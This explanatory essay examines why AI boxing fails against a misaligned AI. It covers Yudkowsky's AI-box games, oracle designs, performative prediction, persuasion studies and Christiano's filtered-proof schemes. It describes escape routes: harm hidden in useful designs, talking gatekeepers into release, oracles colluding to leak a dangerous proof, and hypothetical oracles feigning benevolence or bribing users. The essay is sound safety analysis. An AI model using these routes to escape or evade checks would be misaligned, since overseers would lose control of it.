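# Why closing known channels does not stop a misaligned AI from affecting the world

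## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

AI containment, or boxing, means limiting how an artificial intelligence system can affect the world outside it. People who worry about dangerous AI have proposed it for decades. They would keep the AI off the internet, let it talk only to trained staff, and check whatever it produces. They argue that its aims would then matter less, because it would have no way to act on them. Critics reply that this fails because the AI can also do harm through the channel it uses for useful work, and because nobody can show that they have found every other channel, especially when the AI is better at finding them than they are.

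A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It need not be malicious or conscious. For example, if a shop's automated assistant was rewarded in training for every complaint it closed, it might steer customers away from refunds the shop owes them, because a complaint also closes when the customer gives up. That assistant would be misaligned in a small way.

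A channel is any causal route by which what happens inside an AI system changes something outside it. For example, a navigation app's spoken directions are a channel because the driver turns the car in response to them. The definition is deliberately broad, and includes routes that are not cables and routes that nobody built as channels. An attack vector, a term from computer security, is a channel considered as a way to do harm. An email inbox that receives ordinary messages is an attack vector when a forged invoice arrives in it. Because the two terms refer to the same thing, a defender cannot simply remove the attack vectors and keep the channels.

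A box is an arrangement that limits an AI to a few chosen channels. A homework helper that can show text on a pupil's screen, but cannot open web pages or message anyone, sits in a simple box. An oracle is an AI that may only answer questions, such as a reference program that suggests diagnoses to a doctor but cannot order a test or a drug. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes an AI that answers questions and has no goals of its own. Removing an AI's goals is a different proposal from boxing it, which changes only what the AI can reach.

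### The argument in five steps

1. An AI with no channel to the world is harmless and useless.
2. A channel that lets an AI help can also carry harm.
3. Nobody can show that a list of the unintended channels is complete.
4. An adversary abler than the defender searches where the defender has not looked.
5. So closing the known channels is not enough to make a misaligned AI safe.

The usual picture for step 1 comes from two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) imagine computers under a dozen metres of concrete, with nobody ever allowed near them. An AI running there could not hurt anyone, but it also could not do anything useful, such as cure cancer. Having no channel at all is a stricter condition than it looks. Chalmers considered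 raising AI systems inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak, and concluded that a perfectly leakproof world of this kind is "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI is of no interest to people unless it affects them in some way. They must at least be able to observe it, and once they do, information has already come out and affected them.

Step 2 holds because an AI is useful only if it changes something, and any route that carries good changes can also carry bad ones. If an AI designs a new drug, any flaw that its users cannot see would reach them in the same document as the useful design. Users who could check every consequence of the design would have had less need of the AI. Putting a trusted person in between does not help much, since someone who carries out instructions she does not fully understand is in effect acting for the AI (Yudkowsky and Soares call her Alice).

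Step 3 turns from what a channel carries to what the defender knows. To build a box, the defender has to list the ways out and close them, so the box is only as good as the list. A list with one item missing looks the same as a complete one. An overlooked channel might do no harm for years if leaks happened only by chance, but in step 4 the defender faces an AI that looks for such channels and knows more about where to find them. The missing item is then the one that matters most, and it may be somewhere the defender had no reason to consider.

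### Two problems in one

The five steps contain two separate problems: the channel that the developers leave open on purpose, because the AI would be useless without it, and the channel that nobody knew about. The computer security terms for these come from *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which distinguishes legitimate channels, the outputs that a confined program is meant to produce, from covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information.

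Arguments about boxing often confuse the problem of the open channel with the problem of unknown channels. The two call for different remedies. For the open channel, a defender can try to narrow what passes through it or check each output before anyone acts on it, but neither measure affects a channel that nobody has noticed. Against unknown channels, the defender can search harder, simplify the system, or try to prove that no others exist, but even a complete, proven list of channels would still include the intended one. To reject step 5, a critic has to answer both problems. It is not enough to show only that an oracle's answers are safe to read, or only that the system has no unintended channels.

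The problems also make each other worse. Chalmers points out that the people who build a sealed world will keep some means of opening it, since many of the benefits they hope for depend on giving the AI more access later. An AI that can talk to them can use that channel to argue for reopening the closed ones, for instance by telling them about the diseases it would cure.

Yudkowsky and Soares complain that readers often reduce their argument to the claim that a sufficiently smart AI could talk even a paranoid gatekeeper into letting it out. They think it likely could, but their argument does not depend on this. Even if nothing could persuade the gatekeeper, and she passed on only the designs that the developers asked for, the AI could still affect the world through those designs.

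### What the argument assumes and what it leaves alone

The argument depends mainly on two assumptions about the AI, that it has ends its operators would reject and that it can plan for them. The complaints assistant meets only the first. It does whatever harm its training happened to produce, and if the shop takes away its power to refuse refunds, it will not look for another way. The argument concerns a system that can take account of its own situation, including the fact that its operators would stop it if they understood what it was doing. Chalmers explicitly assumes that AI systems have goals and preferences. He grants that this may be a sort of anthropomorphism but keeps it as a reasonable working assumption. He thinks that building systems without goals might be a useful first stage, but that it would not last because somebody would eventually build autonomous ones.

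The conclusion depends on developers producing an AI with aims that humans do not share. Someone who expects them to produce only systems that share human aims, or that have no aims, can accept all five steps without being alarmed. An aligned AI might still make mistakes, even serious ones, through its open channels, but it would not be looking for channels that the list leaves out.

Step 4 adds a third assumption, about the AI's ability relative to humans, which can be weaker or stronger. Chalmers distinguishes AI at the human level, AI that surpasses the most intelligent human, and AI that is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He calls confinement all but hopeless only for the last of these. He recommends it for the early stages, arguing that developers should start their systems in virtual worlds and avoid communicating with them. This gives people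 time to watch the systems without handing over control, he argues, and is almost certainly safer than giving them bodies.

That recommendation is consistent with the five steps, which don't imply that harm is certain or that restrictions are worthless. Step 2 is only the claim that a useful channel can carry harm. Restrictions can be useful even if they can be bypassed, just as a lock that a skilled burglar can open still keeps out most people.

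Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger claim, that developers who open a box far enough to benefit from the AI inside have already given up the protection the box offered. The five steps alone show only that a box cannot guarantee safety. The stronger claim also requires that the AI be misaligned and able enough to exploit what the box leaves open. Yudkowsky and Soares believe both of superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods, and they argue for this at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A reader can find the boxing argument sound without being convinced by the book.

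### A short history

The question is older than the worry about AI. In 1973 Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without the program leaking the data to its owner. His adversary was human, the program's owner, and the harm was a loss of secrets. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about a box for AI, sealed hardware with a single line of communication to its programmers. He predicted that an AI beyond human intelligence would talk them into opening it, and he tried to make this plausible by role-play, typing the part of the AI while a volunteer who had sworn never to give in played the gatekeeper. By his account in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible*, he won the early games and lost two of three later ones. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, and Yudkowsky called the results strictly anecdotal.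 Chalmers brought the subject to academic philosophers in 2010. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then covered boxing alongside other methods of limiting what an AI can do, and discussed oracles at length. By 2022 Yudkowsky had put his view in its strongest form, that boxing can work only on relatively weak systems, because the human operators are themselves a security weakness and because people cannot check a plan that rests on facts they do not know. In 2025 he and Soares repeated the old argument, but called the idea that AI companies might try to keep advanced AI in a box "rather quaint".

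### Practice in late 2026

Sceptics used to tell Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody would be foolish enough to give an AI much freedom of action. Companies' behaviour has made that objection outdated. Yudkowsky and Soares observed that by 2025, developers were training their systems on computers connected to the internet and letting them run code, with limits that regularly failed, while smaller firms connected each new model to every tool they could find.

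Since then, the companies have begun selling these connections as a product, in the form of agents, AI systems that act for their users instead of only answering them. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) uses email to explain the difference. A chatbot helps draft a reply, while an agent can in theory receive the message, work out what its user might want to say, and send the reply on its own. Muse, which Meta launched in September 2026, can also open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

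OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, in the same month. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that a Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whichever accounts its user connects. On 2 December the company extended the service from subscribers who pay $100 a month to those who pay $20. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives household examples. In one, a Dot notices that an internet bill has gone up and looks for a better deal. In another, it finds that a television bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. Each Dot has its own computer, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), and Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that each will soon have its own email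 address.

These agents run under restrictions. Muse works inside a dedicated virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that keeps the agent and its user's data separate from other systems. When a Dot makes a purchase, it never sees the card number, and OpenAI promises a security check every time (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The user reviews the items and approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan.

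But the companies treat some of these limits as provisional. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that the eventual goal is to give the agents more control over buying. OpenAI is also asking websites to make sure they do not block agents by accident, while some retailers ban them outright.

These announcements show which side of the trade-off in step 1 developers have chosen, though they are not evidence that Dots or Muse are misaligned. Nearly every channel they describe was opened on purpose and is advertised as a benefit, so the problem of the useful channel arises every time a user connects an account. Each connection also makes the system larger, which lengthens the list of unintended routes that a defender would have to identify in full. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the trend to money and competition. An AI that can read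 its user's email makes more money than one that cannot, and they expect that a company that kept its AI tightly confined would lose out to a more reckless competitor.

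## Why a channel that lets an AI help also lets it do harm

Competition may explain why companies connect their AI systems to so much, but in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* Yudkowsky and Soares argue that confinement would fail even at a company that resisted this pressure. As long as the company wants something from the AI, it has to let some of the AI's work out, and it has no way to let out only the good part.

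### The bunker and Alice

An AI running on computers under a dozen metres of concrete is harmless but useless. Suppose its developers then let it talk to one person, Alice, in the hope of getting technology that no human could have invented. Alice will have to do many things whose purpose she does not fully understand. Yudkowsky and Soares write that she then serves as the AI's arms and legs.

Suppose the developers ask for a better battery and the AI supplies a recipe with forty steps. Alice follows it, and the battery works. Some of the steps may serve a purpose unrelated to batteries, but she cannot tell, because she did not know beforehand what a recipe for such a battery should contain. The AI has not persuaded her of anything or asked to be let out, and everything it told her may be true. This could happen even if she were the most suspicious and incorruptible person the developers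 could find.

People often follow instructions they do not understand, as when patients take pills or builders work from an engineer's drawings. This is fairly safe because other doctors and engineers can check the work, and because whoever wrote the instructions wants roughly what other people want. Alice has neither safeguard if the AI is misaligned and more capable than every expert she could ask. Yudkowsky and Soares compare her to someone examining a machine from an advanced alien race that has a strong incentive to trick her. The example therefore depends on the AI being more capable than the best human checker. If the AI is only about as good at chemistry as Alice's colleagues, she can ask them to check the recipe.

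In *AGI Ruin*, his numbered list of obstacles to surviving artificial general intelligence (AGI), Yudkowsky gives two separate reasons why a wide gap would defeat the colleagues as well. The first (item 29) is that an AGI's outputs pass through a huge domain that people only partly know before having their real consequences, so people cannot tell whether those consequences will be good by inspecting the outputs. The second (item 30) is that a plan people could not have made themselves must rest on something the AI has worked out and they have not, at the very least the fact that these actions lead to the result they want. They therefore cannot use their own knowledge to work out everything else the actions will do. Yudkowsky adds that if people could foresee all the effects of an AI's plans, that AI would be much weaker than they are in the relevant field.

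Item 29 is true of human work too. The chemists who introduced CFCs as refrigerants around 1930 knew the formula of every molecule, but scientists did not realise until the 1970s that CFCs could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Nobody had chosen CFCs for that effect, but a misaligned AI might choose an output because it has a hidden effect of this kind, while its users test only whether the output does the job they wanted.

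Yudkowsky is right in item 30 if checking a plan means foreseeing all its effects, but more limited checks are still useful. People can often confirm that something works when they could not have invented it, though a test answers only the question the tester thought of. If the battery holds its charge, Alice learns that the recipe makes a battery, but not what else it does. The developers could also build one battery, watch it for a year and then build a hundred. This would catch harm that appears early and on a small scale, but it would work less well against an AI that knew about the trial and could choose harm that comes later. Some proposals avoid the difficulty by asking only for outputs that people or machines can verify completely, which makes the AI less useful.

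An AI may be able to get out of a simulated world without talking to anyone. Chalmers holds that merely watching a sealed world lets information out, and he adds that its makers would also have to stop information from leaking in. A vastly superhuman AI that had read human texts could model its observers' psychology and behave in ways that would lead them to let it out. It might even learn something about its designers from the design of its world. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers describes a safer case, in which superintelligent beings run millions of simulations without observing them and gather statistics at the end. He thinks the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that somebody observes. Gathering statistics also lets information out, but much less than observing does.

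### Counting what a check leaves open

We can measure in bits how much choice an AI keeps after a check. One bit is a choice between two options, two bits a choice among four, and *n* bits a choice among 2ⁿ. If an AI can produce *N* different outputs and a check accepts *A* of them, the AI keeps log₂(*A*) bits of choice. The check has removed log₂(*N*/*A*) bits, which measures how strict it is.

A 200-bit output is as long as 25 characters of plain text at eight bits each, and there are 2²⁰⁰ possible outputs of that length. If the check passes only one in 2⁴⁰ of them, or roughly one in a trillion, it removes 40 bits of choice and leaves 160. The AI can still choose among 2¹⁶⁰ outputs, a number with 49 digits.

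A further check, equally strict and independent of the existing one, would leave 120 bits, and five such checks in total would bring the count to zero. But each extra character in the output adds eight bits, and designs for useful things run to thousands of characters. If the check keeps passing the same share of outputs, the AI regains all the bits the check removed once the developers allow it five more characters.

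The arithmetic can also favour the developers. Very few strings of characters describe a working battery, perhaps far fewer than one in a trillion. If a task has exactly one right answer, as a sum does, then *A* is 1 and the AI can only decide whether to give it. But for most tasks worth giving to a superhuman AI, nobody knows *A*. The developers asked the AI because they had no satisfactory design, so they don't know how many different designs would satisfy them.

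The count also has to include all the messages that people combine. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, imagine developers who are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but who have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They might ask two oracles for five bits each. Each half would be safe alone, but nobody has vetted the 1,024 combinations, and the oracles could collude by giving halves that are dangerous together. A single oracle that cares about its long-run reward could do the same over a series of answers.

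### When free choices become dangerous

An AI can do harm on purpose through a checked channel only if it can choose among the outputs that pass the check, at least one of those outputs is harmful, and it can recognise a harmful one. The number of free bits measures how much choice the AI has, not how much damage it could do. A program that draws patterns for birthday cards has thousands of free bits, but hardly any pattern would hurt the person who gets the card. An AI that tells an inspector only whether a bridge is safe has a single bit, and the wrong answer could kill people.

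The number of harmful outputs that pass a check depends on how rare they are and what the check tests. Suppose one output in 2¹⁰⁰ is harmful and the check tests only quality, so harmful outputs pass as often as others. Then about 2⁶⁰ of the 2¹⁶⁰ accepted outputs, or more than a billion billion, are harmful. If only one output in 2²⁰⁰ is harmful, probably none of the accepted outputs are. A check that tests directly for harm can remove harmful outputs while still accepting almost as many outputs, so a good safety test may protect people better than a much stricter quality test.

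An AI that can recognize harmful outputs can do harm at will rather than by rare accident. If one accepted output in a million is harmful and the AI cannot tell which, it will do harm about once in a million answers. An AI that can tell may do harm the first time it wants to. A long record of harmless answers is therefore only weak evidence that such an AI will remain harmless, though it would be good evidence if the AI were choosing blindly.

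New technology is likely to meet both conditions. A design for a new material or medicine leaves many details open, people turn it into a physical thing, and its effects depend on facts the users don't have. To find designs that work, the AI must be good at predicting what designs do, and it can use the same skill to identify the ones that do harm. Yudkowsky, in the MIRI version of his list, gives the analogy that any method of driving red cars also works for blue ones. Long plans are similar, because the harm can lie in a combination of steps, each of which looks sensible to the person who approves it.

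Tasks such as sorting a list of names or choosing a chess move are at the other extreme. Every legal chess move is harmless, however well the AI plays. In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares note that no vast economic breakthrough followed when computers overtook humans at chess in the 1990s. They think this is because the abilities that make an AI economically important are general.

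Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a suggestion they heard years ago from senior figures in AI, which was to use a powerful AI only to persuade politicians around the world to ban dangerous AI development. The AI would never use a robot or a laboratory. But politicians would be wary of a machine known for convincing anyone of anything, and to win them over it would have to model people in detail and steer them towards an unlikely outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that "just talking" is not a narrow task. An AI that produces only words is therefore not narrow in the way a chess program is.

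Step 2 of the argument, that a channel which lets an AI help can also carry harm, is most plausible for inventions and long plans, which are what people hope to get from superhuman AI. Some other useful channels can carry too little harm to worry about.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Armstrong and O'Rourke write that even a perfectly boxed AI can affect the world through its answers. This includes an oracle asked for forecasts, which might seem safer than an inventor because it only describes the world. Their model assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead to its release, and that release brings the highest reward. Under these assumptions, the oracle chooses that output. The model does not show that such an output exists, because it assumes so from the start. Forecasts are better evidence that answers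 affect the world, because people can observe the effect with quite ordinary systems.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on the subject, defines performative prediction as a situation in which making a prediction can change reality, especially the part being predicted. For example, the property website Zillow's published estimates of house prices directly affect what houses sell for, according to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022). A traffic forecast can make itself wrong if drivers hear about the expected jam and take another road. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives an example in which this is the purpose, where someone predicts that a person will develop a medical condition in order to prevent it. The paper describes predictions as performative whenever they concern people.

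The problem worried economists long before machine learning. As *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts, Oskar Morgenstern thought that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Later scholars replied that a forecaster can in principle allow for this. If *p* is the published prediction and *f*(*p*) is the outcome once people have read it, the forecaster needs a *p* for which *f*(*p*) = *p*. When predictions and outcomes both lie between 0 and 100 per cent, such a *p* always exists as long as *f* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data, but also shows that these accurate predictions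 are often undesirable.

One concern is that the oracle may have several accurate predictions to choose from. Suppose a bank's customers follow the news. If the oracle predicts that 5 per cent of them will withdraw their savings this week, 5 per cent do. If it predicts 95 per cent, the others panic and 95 per cent do. A check that tests only accuracy accepts either prediction, so the oracle's choice between them, a single bit, determines whether the bank survives.

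An AI can also choose how to word its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) considers an oracle whose programmers tell it to give the answer most likely to come true. The more freedom they give it over wording, the more easily it can find wording that brings the predicted event about. This is particularly unwelcome for questions about future risks, since the people who ask them want warnings that help prevent those events.

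An oracle that aims only to be right can also push the world in some direction. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, each company earns a fixed amount. If investors and customers do see it, the company earns 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of whatever the oracle predicted. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. For this company, only a published prediction of 10.5 would come true. An oracle that learned from its published predictions and was rewarded for accuracy would drift up to that figure, and the company would earn 75 per cent more than it would without the forecast.

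Armstrong and O'Rourke used the example to test a remedy they call a counterfactual oracle. At random times, an automatic system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward. It therefore learns to predict what would happen if nobody read the prediction. In the test, its error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

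This removes the incentive to make predictions come true, but it does not stop published predictions from changing the profits. It also assumes the oracle wants only the reward. A misaligned AI that had acquired other goals in training could still pursue them through the answers people read.

### The reader as part of the channel

An AI's answer affects the bank or the battery only if somebody acts on it, so the person who reads it is part of the channel. She is also one of the checks, because the developers rely on her to refuse to act if something looks wrong. The role-play that Yudkowsky began in 2002 is still the best-known attempt to find out how reliable such a person is.

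Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in private text chats, with Nathan Russell as gatekeeper in March and David McFadzean in July. He promised to pay them 10 and 20 dollars respectively if he failed to talk his way out. The rules he later wrote, based on these sessions, require the conversation to last at least two hours. The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper anything of value in the real world. The gatekeeper may refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none, but has to keep talking. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine how an AI would persuade them.

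The sessions prove very little. There were only a few, and their contents are secret, so nobody can judge whether the same words would have worked on someone guarding a real AI. In the first two, a player who gave in lost only a small prize and some pride. Gatekeepers in the later sessions staked thousands of dollars of their own money, and Yudkowsky's defeats there show that some people hold out, at least against a human. Someone who thinks human guards are unreliable can still point out that Yudkowsky sometimes won without superhuman abilities.

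More importantly, the rules don't cover what happened to Alice. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily releases it. If the gatekeeper accepts a complicated blueprint for a miniature factory from the AI, that doesn't count as a win, even though a real AI could use the blueprint to escape. The sessions therefore did not test the argument about useful designs.

Experiments with real AI systems provide better evidence about persuasion. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people held ten-minute debates against either another person or OpenAI's model GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Half the opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent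 after the debate were 81 per cent higher than against a human opponent without them. This means GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64 per cent of the cases where the two differed. Without the facts, GPT-4's lead over humans was not statistically significant.

Salvi and colleagues originally concluded that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. They withdrew that conclusion in their *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the data was not significant (P = 0.07).

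A much larger study also suggests that personal data matters little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point to the effect on average. Telling it to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. With that combination, about 30 per cent of the model's factual claims were inaccurate.

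These figures compare AI with no persuasion at all, or with ordinary people. A developer would presumably choose better gatekeepers. No one has tested whether skill in argument would protect them, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters as persuaders, including four world champions. The debaters helped to choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.

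The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. This is probably more worrying than the opinion shifts for anyone who relies on human readers to check an AI's outputs.

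Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that conversations with AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. They found no evidence that effects on attitudes correlated with effects on behaviour, so a developer cannot use an experiment on opinions to predict what a gatekeeper would do. In the comparison with expert humans, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, while talking to AI raised it by 21 pence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose among five books. The share who picked a sponsored book ranged from 22 per cent in one condition, close to the 20 per cent expected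 by chance, to 61 per cent in another.

People in all these studies had agreed to talk about a subject the researchers had chosen. To see what happens in ordinary use, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against each user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten of these users never encountered the subject. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' views by 0.36, about ten times as much.

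This is reassuring about attempts to sway whole populations in secret, but less so about gatekeepers, whose job is to hold long conversations with an AI about its work. Gatekeepers resemble the participants in the open conversation, who changed their views even though they rated the chatbot as much more likely to be trying to persuade them.

These results fall far short of showing that an AI can talk anyone into anything. The participants had no training as guards and little reason to resist, and an average shift of 10 or 15 points on a policy question leaves many people's views unchanged. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and Wagner's team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But that may not help a developer much, because a gatekeeper who approves a design cannot reverse the decision once the factory has built it.

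A developer might keep the AI's messages short, since this removed its advantage over the debaters. That would be a sensible precaution against persuasion, but a 50-word reply could still be long enough to contain a recipe. It runs to about 300 characters, twelve times the length of the 200-bit output in the example above.

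## How far narrow or checkable outputs avoid the problem

Alice could not judge her battery recipe because she did not know what such a recipe should contain. A defender of boxing can reply that developers could instead ask only for outputs whose safety people can judge without trusting the AI, such as a mathematical proof that a simple program can check, or a choice from a short list of harmless answers. A misaligned AI could then do little with the channel, even though it would still be open.

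Limiting a misaligned AI to answering questions does not stop it from affecting the world. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) found that even an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, presents considerable challenges. For example, it might pretend to be benevolent or offer its users bribes. Other proposals therefore restrict which answers are released, or change what the AI gains by giving them.

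### Answers that a machine can check

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (December 2010), Paul Christiano proposed running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on scrambled data without unscrambling it. The developers put in the AI's code and any information it needs, and everything it produces comes out scrambled. An automatic test examines the scrambled output, and the developers decrypt it only if it passes. Christiano's main caveat was that the test must prevent the AI from doing harm through an answer that passes, which depends partly on how many different answers would pass.

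Mathematics suits this arrangement well. Christiano's example in a second post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis was then a famous open problem, and AI helped to prove it in November 2026. Proof checkers such as Lean take a theorem and a proof, both written in a formal language, and confirm that every step follows from the ones before it, regardless of who wrote the proof or why.

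Several of the AI-found proofs of 2026 have passed such a check. On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof had a Lean version by the next day, and OpenAI published both (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). The startup Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. That proof also has a Lean certificate, and Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

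People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended and that the checking program is sound, but neither task requires knowing anything about the AI's motives. These theorems therefore show that people can safely rely on some work they had failed to do themselves for decades. They don't refute Yudkowsky's claim that people cannot foresee all the effects of a superhuman plan, because checking a proof does not involve foreseeing anything.

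### Taking away the choice among correct answers

A theorem can have many valid proofs, so an AI asked for one can choose among them. Christiano worried that a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis might also contain an encoded threat that tricked its readers into giving the AI more influence. He therefore considered a filter that checks the proof and reveals only whether the AI found a valid one. The filter always reports at a fixed time, so the AI cannot send a message through the timing of the report, and people receive only a single bit.

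For a theorem, that bit has some value because it tells mathematicians that the theorem is true. But they would lose the ideas in the proof, which many of them value more. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners argue that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

Christiano thought he could recover a whole proof from one-bit answers. Suppose the shortest proof an AI can find, written in zeros and ones, is 101. The developers ask for a proof one digit long, then two, then three, and the filter returns no, no and yes. They then ask for a three-digit proof that begins with 0 (no), with 10 (yes) and with 100 (no). After six questions they know the proof is 101, although no AI chose to show it.

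Each question goes to a new AI. The developers reward it if it gives the filter a proof and destroy it if it does not. It cannot fake a yes, because the filter checks the proof, so it can lie only by withholding a proof it could have given.

Asking for one digit at a time would be slow, so Christiano also sketched a faster method. The developers add random conditions, each satisfied by about half of all possible proofs. If there are a million valid proofs, about twenty conditions leave roughly one, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. The last AI can then send the whole proof, because it can find only one valid proof that meets every condition. Christiano estimated that a proof a trillion digits long would take about 80 questions.

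He later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all", and referred to objections from his readers. One objection in the comments is that the AIs might cooperate without communicating. If each can predict what the others will do, they might all hold back the harmless proofs and supply only one that helps a future AI to escape. Each would risk destruction but might expect to gain more from the escape than it lost. In item 35 of the MIRI version of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky makes the general point that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent.

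The scheme could survive this objection if each AI cared most about its own immediate reward. Christiano suggested building an AI that wants people to press a reward button before they press a punishment button. He thought this much easier than giving an AI good values, and it may be. But the developers would still have to give a very capable AI a goal of their choosing and be sure it kept that goal, which a box was supposed to make unnecessary.

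Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a simpler design called a low-bandwidth oracle, in which the AI picks one answer from a list the developers wrote. For example, the developers might list 16 companies and ask which one's shares will do best next week. The AI's answer then carries at most four bits of information, and the developers reward the AI according to how its pick performs. Under one formula that Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest, picking the best company earns a reward of 1, the fourth best 0.8, and the worst 0.

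The method also works for some questions with no obvious right answer. To find out which of several research projects deserves funding, the developers could fund the AI's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the AI according to how much better its choice turns out. People can judge the two projects' results as subjectively as they like.

The low-bandwidth oracle is poorly suited to questions whose answers can come true because people believe them, such as whether there will be a bank run. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. The developers also have to know that every answer on the list is safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones, but this means guessing how much a far more capable mind could do with a few words. The guess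 is fairly easy for a yes or no, but for a paragraph it is hardly better than trusting Alice's judgement of the recipe.

### Removing the reason to misuse an answer

The developers could instead let the AI give long answers and make sure that it gains nothing by misusing them. The counterfactual oracle, which learns only from predictions that nobody reads, is an example. Armstrong and O'Rourke write its reward as

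*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *o* is the oracle's answer, *F* is the true value and *S* is a score for accuracy. *I* is 1 when the system hides the answer and 0 when people read it. The score has to make honesty the best policy, and −(*F* − *o*)² does this. If the oracle thinks that a company's profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, answering 6 costs it 4 points either way, while answering 8 costs it 0 or 16, which averages 8. Its best answer is the average it really expects.

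This oracle can answer at any length, but only questions that an automatic system can score later. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment works. The answers are informative only if somebody tests the treatment in the cases where the answer stays hidden. People must also avoid asking a second oracle the same question after the system hides the first one's answer, because the first oracle might expect this and predict a world in which they have read the second answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are hidden only inside the model the oracle plans with.

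A counterfactual oracle predicts what will happen if nobody hears its prediction. This makes it well suited to warnings, but much less useful to someone who wants to know what will happen if she follows its advice.

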